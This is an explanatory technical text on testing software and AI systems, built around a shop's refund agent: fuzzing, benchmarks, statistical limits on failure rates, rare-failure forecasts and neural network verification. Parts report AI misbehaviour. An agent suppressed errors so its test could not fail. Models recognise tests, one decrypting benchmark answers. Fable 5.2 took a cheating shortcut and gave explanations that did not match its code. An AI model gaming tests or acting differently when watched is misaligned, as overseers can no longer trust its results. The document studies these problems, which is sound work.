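A sequence also needs an oracle for each step. One option is a reference version, a simple implementation that may be slow but is easy to trust. For the gate, the shop could translate the function `run` from the Lean proof into Python and compare its total with the ledger's after every request. Amazon tests Cedar, its language for access rules, in a similar way. Matklad used this kind of comparison to look for a known bug in a Rust library for regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Given the pattern `.abb|b` and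 the text `zabb`, the library returned only `b`, although the whole text matches. The test found a different bug before it found this one. Matklad admits that this is weak evidence for the method because the bug was already known, though finding the other bug adds some support.

A program and its reference version can agree and both be wrong. If the shop's programmers misread the daily limit as a limit per session and wrote both versions that way, the test would still pass.

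### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs. *A bit of demystification*, a text for programmers, describes it as closely related to property-based testing and common in security-critical code. A typical fuzzer starts from a valid input, changes it at random and tracks which parts of the code run, so that it can steer towards parts it has not reached. It usually checks only for crashes, so nobody has to write a rule about correct output. That makes fuzzing easy to apply, but it would miss our overflow, because the gate does not crash when it approves four billion.

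Developers can get around this by adding the rule to the program as a check that stops it when the rule is broken. The fuzzer can then detect a violation as a crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system that extends this method. A language model proposes rules about the code, and the fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to breaking one. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents built for the same task. For the gate, a fuzzer could favour larger sums and so move towards the overflow, whereas independent random draws don't get progressively closer to it.

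### Rules for a model whose right answer nobody knows

The learned model in the refund agent has no reference version, and often nobody can say what it should have proposed. A metamorphic rule avoids this problem by comparing the answers to related inputs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), which a test can check without the correct value of sin(*x*).

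To test the refund agent, the shop could take a conversation in which Anna asks for 30 back because a vase arrived broken, and change only the name to Ahmed. The proposed refund should stay the same. The test doesn't depend on whether 30 is the right amount, so the shop can run it on thousands of conversations that no staff member has judged. If the model picks its words partly at random, two runs on identical text may also differ, so the shop has to run each version several times before concluding that the name caused a difference.

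Passing a property-based test shows only that a model's outputs are consistent, not that they are correct. A model that refunds everyone passes, just as a function that always returns 0 satisfies the rule about sines.

The rule itself can also be doubtful. Suppose it requires the model to give the same answer when a customer's message is reworded. A program that generates rewordings might turn "the vase was broken when it arrived" into "the vase broke when it arrived". The second sentence leaves open whether the customer dropped it, so a careful model could reasonably propose a refund for the first and ask a question about the second. Somebody has to decide whether two texts mean the same, which requires much of the judgement that the metamorphic rule was meant to avoid. Changing a name is safer because the shop can say in advance that names must not matter.

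### How many bugs the tests find

Researchers often measure how well tests find bugs by planting small faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests catch. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute value function that checks whether *x* ≥ 0, and a mutant that checks whether *x* = 0 instead. A test of the single value 0 passes on both versions, but a property-based test that tries positive numbers catches the mutant.

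In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their tests into 12 categories. They then planted mutants (small, deliberate changes to the code) in 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which typically checks a few hand-picked examples. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection contains something were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. Of the mutants the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs.

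That last figure is not a good reason for the shop to stop after 20 inputs. By the formula above, 20 independent inputs have an even chance of finding a fault only if it affects at least about 3.4% of all inputs. Most of the mutants found therefore probably affected a relatively large share of inputs, and the figure excludes mutants that no test found.

The advantage per test also doesn't show how much property-based tests add to a suite that already has many example tests. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, property-based tests for four modules caught 6 to 33 times as many mutants per test as example tests. Yet they caught only four mutants that the example tests had missed, one of them only after a repair to the tests. The two kinds of tests overlapped much less in the projects that Ravi and Coblenz studied, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the tests a project already has.

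Maaz and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to look for real bugs in 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules, wrote Hypothesis tests and examined the failures. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the top 80% by an automatic score, and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the highest final score, 18 were valid. One real bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

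The team's estimate of about $10 per valid bug is probably a little low, because it applies the 56% to all the reports, including the lowest-scoring fifth that the sample left out. The two reviewers also often disagreed at first about what counted as a bug. Sometimes the agent had the wrong rule. It reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that were not Sundays, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates followed a different calendar. In another run, the agent wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors, so the test could not fail. It noticed this on review, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

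A December 2026 experiment at Anthropic shows how much finding logic bugs depends on knowing the rule they break. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as program behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the program should work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code for 21 known bugs from four open-source projects. In half of the trials, they also supplied the rule that the bug broke. The model had three runs per bug and method, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. It succeeded if an input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently.

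| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by the model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 that the model found by reading |

Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that lead to a failure. Property-based testing was not one of the four methods, but fuzzing with a known rule, which is similar, found only one bug. So a correct rule is not enough if the search rarely reaches inputs that violate it. The rule helped much more when the model could work out a suitable input from the code. The comparison covered only 21 bugs, 17 of them from two projects, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for other software.

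Fuzzing does much better on other targets. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer with a system based on a language model, both of which Google runs regularly on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the language-model system found 45, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments suggested a potential overlap of about 60%. Even at 60%, each tool would find vulnerabilities that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

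## What does conventional testing establish about a learned model?

Changing a customer's name from Anna to Ahmed can show that the model's proposals are inconsistent, but not how often they are wrong. To measure that, the shop has to let the model handle conversations and have someone judge the outcomes. The shop hopes to show that the model proposes an unjustified refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Benchmarks, adversarial tests and field trials all find mistakes, but of the three, only field trials directly measure how often the model makes them in use.

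### Benchmarks, adversarial tests and field trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and its result is the average score. If the shop wrote 500 test conversations and the model handled 490 correctly, the model would score 98%. Its error rate with real customers would be 2% only if their conversations resembled those in the test.

Benchmark authors often choose tasks for reasons other than matching everyday use. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) introduced *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. When they wrote the questions on which the rest of the benchmark builds, they kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses,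 but users' everyday questions are not selected this way, so the scores do not estimate how often a user will see a mistake.

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make the model fail. A single success proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it will occur. If a tester finds that an invented story about a broken vase always gets a refund, the shop still doesn't know how many customers will tell it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss common ones by trying the wrong inputs, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

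A field trial tests the model under real conditions. The shop could let the model propose refunds for a month while staff decide each case themselves, and then count the unjustified proposals. This gives the rate of unjustified proposals for that month's customers. Such trials can contradict the impression benchmarks give. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

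### What an average score hides

Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family only if the model solved all four variants consistently over repeated tries. By that measure the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success was enough, so they were able to solve these tasks but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the at-least-once and consistent scores ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

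An average cannot reveal such a gap, because very different models can have the same average. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time. One always fails on the same 3% of tasks and never on the others. The other has an independent 3% chance of failing each time it tries any task. If both try each task four times, the first is right every time on 97% of the tasks, but the second on only about 89%, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885.

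The two models would cause the shop different problems. With the first, a dishonest customer gains nothing by resending a story that failed, but a story that works once will work every time. With the second, any false story has a 3% chance of working each time it is sent, so 23 tries give the customer an even chance of success.

The average also depends on the mix of tasks. In Humanity's First Exam, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A shop whose customers send photographs of broken vases should therefore look at the image results, because the overall score would overstate how well the model handles such requests. For a shop that handles only text, the overall score would be too low. Using a benchmark score as evidence requires the results by type of task and from repeated tries, as well as the average.

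### What a clean test shows

Suppose the shop draws *n* conversations at random, and staff find no unjustified proposal in any of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gave the chance that a property-based test misses a fault. Here the shop wants to know how large *p* could be without making the clean result surprising. By convention, it draws the line where that result would have a chance of only 5%:

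(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 clean conversations, it is 0.000998, just below 1 in 1,000. The shop can now make its claim, but a rate at that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 unjustified proposals in a million conversations.

If staff find a single unjustified proposal among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. To support the original claim despite that failure, the shop would have needed to sample about 4,740 conversations.

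The 95% means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a test of this size would come out clean at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To say how probable a given rate is, the shop would also need to assume how likely each rate was before the test. For example, someone who started out thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should give only about even odds that the next 3,000 conversations will all be clean too.

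### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show in practice. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the shop would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that controls systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. If the chance of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, the average time between failures must be at least about 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, engineers running one copy of the system would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

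Testing would still take too long if engineers repaired each bug and extrapolated from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. The refund agent seems closer to this case than an autopilot is, because the shop could run many simulated conversations at once. However, someone also has to judge whether each proposal was justified, and at one minute per conversation, judging 3 billion would take about 5,700 years of uninterrupted work.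 Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) on the limits of what anyone can show when software needs ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

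Failure rates can still be useful at more modest levels. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing can readily support the shop's target of 1 in 1,000. But Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the rule of 3/*n*, supporting that rate takes about 34,000 years of operation without a failure.

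### What the limit assumes

The calculation is exact, but it applies to the shop's agent only under several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The sampled conversations have to represent those the agent will handle. Suppose the sample is entirely in English, but 1% of customers write in Portuguese, and the model makes an unjustified proposal in a fifth of their conversations. Those conversations alone add 2 failures per 1,000 overall, twice the limit the shop thought it had established. Sampling from a trial with real customers helps, though, as Jones and colleagues note, it cannot account for changes over time.

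The conversations also have to be independent. Suppose staff wrote 750 stories and worded each in four ways, making 3,000 conversations. If the model treats all four wordings of a story alike, the test covers only 750 separate cases, and the limit is about 4 in 1,000. Humanity's First Exam also groups related prompts into families, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam's researchers calculate their margins of error from whole families rather than single prompts.

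The model must stay the same during and after the test. A team that finds a failure, rewrites the model's instructions and tests again can get a clean result by chance. Suppose the rewrites make no real difference and the model still fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations. Each test of 3,000 conversations then has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the team has about an even chance of a clean result within 14 tests. If it reports only the clean test, the 95% limit is not valid.

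The limit no longer applies once people look for stories that fool the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their inputs to the model in this way, and the failure rate can then rise far above the measured one. The measured rate is therefore a poor defence against fraud, and the shop still needs the gate.

The result also depends on how accurately people or programs judge the answers. If staff notice only half of the unjustified proposals, 3,000 apparently clean conversations support an upper limit of 2 unjustified proposals per 1,000 conversations instead of 1. Grading errors can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly might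 score only 84%. The researchers selected these questions for their study, so the share of faulty answers may be different in the rest of the exam.

When a model's explanation conflicts with a grader's verdict, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an automated grader that marked some runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice first suspected bugs in the grader, but then found that the grader was right, because the numbers in those explanations did not match the numbers in the model's code.

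### When a model can recognise a test

A test also predicts little if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Conventional software seldom raises this problem, but a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as a customer named "Test Customer" or an order numbered 12345. In the extreme case, a model that recognised every test and made mistakes only outside tests would complete 3,000 test conversations without a mistake, whatever its failure rate in use.

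Some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recognise tests. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models had shown almost none of this ability a few months earlier.

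For the shop, it matters whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and in which direction. Early evidence suggested that recognition made models behave better. As Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions. That effect would make test results too optimistic. In 2026, however, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. It took more unethical actions when its reasoning treated the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge.

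*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI. It compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests were too pessimistic, at least for these models and tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was not.

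In a small experiment by peralice, the test environment offered a shortcut that amounted to cheating, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, rather artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the contrast suggests that a new version of a model may respond to being tested even if the previous one did not.

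Developers have only begun to measure the effect. In an audit discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. It concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, so nobody can tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

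Since the error can go either way, the shop can't just lower its test results by a standard amount. It can judge a random sample of real conversations and compare their failure rate with that of the simulated ones. OpenAI has started to track this kind of gap for its own safety tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

Jones and colleagues tried to learn more from a small sample by using information that a clean result doesn't show. The same input can produce unwanted behaviour on one run and not on another, and they call the chance that it does so its *elicitation probability*. Two inputs can both produce no unwanted behaviour in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of zero and the other of 1%.

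Small probabilities add up. If the inputs in use have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

With a million conversations that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, this comes to about 63%, even though no single conversation looks dangerous.

Usually, though, a few inputs are much riskier than the rest, so Jones and colleagues forecast the worst ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one input in *n* reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among *n* inputs. They found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law for large *n*, shrinking by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

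Suppose the shop runs each of 1,000 conversations many times to estimate its elicitation probability. The threshold is 0.001 for the riskiest 1% of the conversations and 0.01 for the riskiest 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it continues to fall by a third with each tenfold increase, the shop gets this forecast:

| Conversations (*n*) | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Failure chance of the worst conversation | Basis |
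|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample. They tested this method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

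A factor of ten is a wide margin when the forecast is 1%, and an underestimate in a third of cases is a concern for a safety claim. The forecasts also rest on strong assumptions. The inputs in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test, so the method does not cover a new kind of customer or an attacker who adapts. The trend must also continue beyond the data. The forecasts depend on the ten highest values, which vary from sample to sample. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many inputs as they had tested. They believe the method would extend further, but checking it for billions of inputs would have required a test on that scale.

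To measure an elicitation probability of 0.001 by repetition, the shop would also have to run the conversation thousands of times and judge each result. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most experiments by calculating the probability of one harmful text directly from the model. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of expressing the same content. In a smaller experiment with repeated runs, their predictions of when the worst input would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

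### Certificates over a defined set of prompts

A statistical certificate makes a narrower claim and needs fewer assumptions. The shop first writes a program that generates prompts, which defines their distribution exactly. The program might pick a customer's name from a list of 500, an item from the catalogue, an amount from 1 to 100 and one of 40 stories, each with a stated probability. The shop draws prompts independently, runs the model on each and judges the results. It then calculates an upper limit on the failure rate, using the formula for a clean test or, if the test found failures, the extension of that formula.

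If 3,000 draws produce no failure, the shop can certify with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts from this program. The sample is representative and independent because the shop generated it that way. Unlike the forecasts, the calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. The model must still stay the same and the grader must be right, but the shop can choose a property that is easy to grade. For instance, it could draw pairs of conversations that differ only in the customer's name and certify how often the proposed amounts differ.

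The shop met the sampling assumption by making its claim about conversations generated by its program, but real customers don't use that program. The certificate supports a claim about real customers only if the program generates conversations like theirs and the model treats generated and real conversations alike. The certificate doesn't show that either condition holds.

The guarantee is also only probabilistic. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes probabilistic and statistical verification as a more natural fit for the uncertainty of AI models than formal verification, but notes that it can give only probabilistic guarantees. A model can stay within a limit on its failure rate and still fail every time on certain prompts. Suppose the program produces one particular combination of item and story in 1 of 2,000 draws, and this combination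 always gets an unjustified refund proposal. The certificate's limit of 1 in 1,000 is then correct, and the test has a 22% chance of finding no failures. But a customer who learns the combination can use it every day. To rule out such prompts, the shop would need a bound that holds for every prompt in the set, which requires a proof if the set is too large to test in full.

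## What can be proved about a neural network?

Suppose the shop adds a small neural network that labels customers' photographs of returned goods as "broken" or "intact". A dishonest customer might alter a photograph slightly until the label flips. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, a single photograph has about 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test, but it is sometimes possible to prove that none of them flips the label.

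The property to prove here is called local robustness. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the general form of such properties:

if *x* is in *D*ᵢₙ, then *f*(*x*) is in *D*ₒᵤₜ.

Here *f* is the network, *D*ᵢₙ is a set of inputs and *D*ₒᵤₜ is a set of acceptable outputs. For robustness, *D*ᵢₙ contains every input within a small distance ε of a given input, and *D*ₒᵤₜ contains the outputs that give the same label as that input. Suppose the network scores the original photograph 3 for "broken" and 1 for "intact". The label stays the same if the score for "broken" is higher than the score for "intact" for every input in *D*ᵢₙ.

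This property only compares labels, so it doesn't require a definition of "broken". It also doesn't require the labels to be correct, so a network that labels a photograph of an intact vase "broken" can still be robust around that photograph.

### Bounding the output

A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, *x*), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Bound propagation starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates a range for the result of each operation in turn.

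If *y* = max(0, *x*) − *x* and *x* is between 0 and 1, then *y* is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and −*x* lies between −1 and 0, so adding the ends of these ranges gives bounds of −1 and 1 for *y*. These bounds are too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, which allows the first to be 0 while the second is −1.

A tool can avoid this by keeping each quantity as a linear formula in *x*. Since *x* is never negative here, max(0, *x*) equals *x*, and *y* = *x* − *x* = 0. A tool can also split the range into ten equal pieces. Interval arithmetic then puts *y* between −0.1 and 0.1 on each piece, which is enough if the property only requires *y* to stay above −0.2. But cutting the range of each of the photograph's 3,072 inputs into ten would produce 10³⁰⁷² pieces.

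The function max(0, *x*) bends at 0, so no single linear formula equals it when *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Tools then enclose it between straight lines, with (*x* + 1)/2 above and *ax* below, for any *a* from 0 to 1. If two neurons (units of the network) each compute max(0, *x*) and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the best bounds these lines give are −½ and ½. Treating the two sides of the bend separately proves that the result is 0, because the difference is 0 − 0 for negative *x* and *x* − *x* otherwise.

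Branch and bound combines these steps. The tool calculates bounds that take little compute, splits the problem where those bounds are too loose, and repeats until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it never confirms a false property but may fail to confirm a true one, such as that *y* is 0. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given enough time. A tool that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete but unsound.

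Complete verification can require a lot of computation. Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete for the most common kinds of network and property, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Larger networks have more neurons to split and more layers in which loose bounds accumulate. According to Manino and colleagues, networks with more than a few million neurons are still difficult to verify.

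A much cheaper check gives up completeness. It uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the difference between two scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the difference at the original photograph is *m*, the label is safe within distance ε whenever

*m* > *L*ε.

With *m* = 2, *L* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the difference can fall by at most 1, so the label does not change. With *L* = 30 the check fails, though the photograph may still be robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that such a check takes milliseconds per input and that recent work has applied it to networks with a billion parameters.

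### A proof with a sampled premise

Randomised smoothing, one of the certification methods that *Science of Safe AI* lists, runs the network on many copies of a photograph, each with random noise added, and takes the majority label. It doesn't analyse the inside of the network. The certificate applies to the majority label, which may differ from the network's answer on the original photograph.

Let *p* be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "broken", when the noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A second photograph at distance *d* has noisy copies of its own. If *d* is small compared with σ, the two sets of copies overlap heavily, so the probability of "broken" cannot fall far. In the worst case it falls to

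Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. "Broken" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means *d* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

That inequality is a theorem, but the shop can only estimate *p* by sampling. If the network labels all of 3,000 noisy copies "broken", the formula for a test with no failures gives a 95% lower limit on *p* of about 0.999. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the vote is then safe against changes up to a distance of 0.25 × 3.09 ≈ 0.77. A customer who spread that distance evenly could change every colour value by 0.014 without changing the vote, which is between three and four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

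The certificate therefore combines proof and statistics. Each estimate of *p* has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so if the shop certified 1,000 photographs, it should expect to overestimate *p* for up to 50 of them. More samples extend the distance slowly. Even 30,000 unanimous copies would raise it only to 0.93. But the method works on a network of any size, provided the shop can run it thousands of times per photograph.

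### What current tools can verify

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

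The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular tasks, or about 94%. That does not mean that 94% of the properties held, because 1,182 of the solutions were counterexamples. The total also depends heavily on one benchmark of very small networks, which supplied 1,080 of the tasks. Without it, the share solved is about 91%. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

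| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence keeps its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions roughly respect physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 of 200 |
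| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, was among those solved completely, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformers were far smaller, but their operations are harder to bound. Their benchmark's designers also made it harder on purpose by leaving out images that a simple method could verify or an attack could break. The 61.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the networks are robust or fragile across all images. For the traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

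Our shop could therefore realistically verify a small photo classifier, at least for small pixel changes. The language model that proposes refunds is harder to verify because it is much larger, its inputs are texts of varying length, and the shop cares about far more than whether small changes alter a label.

### Wrong verdicts

A verifier is itself software and is part of the trusted base. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but when the verifier reports a proof there is often nothing comparable to check, because most tools in the competition, unlike Lean, return only a verdict. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

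*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks trained to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks nearby. These inputs are known counterexamples to robustness, and the benchmark keeps the 206 that strong attacks could not find. Any verifier that claims a network is robust around one of these inputs is wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou.

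The first two tools shared a bug in a library they both used to calculate bounds. Some networks shrink an image by averaging the values in a small window as it moves across the image. The library was written as if each move always equaled the window's width. On networks where it didn't, the library gave wrong bounds without warning, and for one network both tools "verified" every planted failure. Running both tools as a cross-check would not have caught the bug, which the developers have fixed.

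The competition's scoring can also leave false proofs undetected. When tools disagree, the organisers require a valid counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. If no tool finds one, a reported proof stands. In 2023, Marabou reported verifying the whole vision-transformer benchmark, but the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for them, because the benchmark's designers removed the images for which attacks could find one.

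Elsewhere, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure false proofs alone. Agate's 955 incorrect results came at least partly from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108 tasks solved and no recorded errors.

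### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a correct verifier usually proves properties of a network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers run networks using floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer should be 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0 because the computer rounds the 1 away. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary between machines or even between runs.

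Rounding can break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as *x* grows. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger number.

Murray tested how much rounding matters in practice, using a robustness certifier that was formally verified for real arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search at the usual distances found no test image whose certificate was false because of rounding. False certificates occurred only at distances of about two millionths or less.

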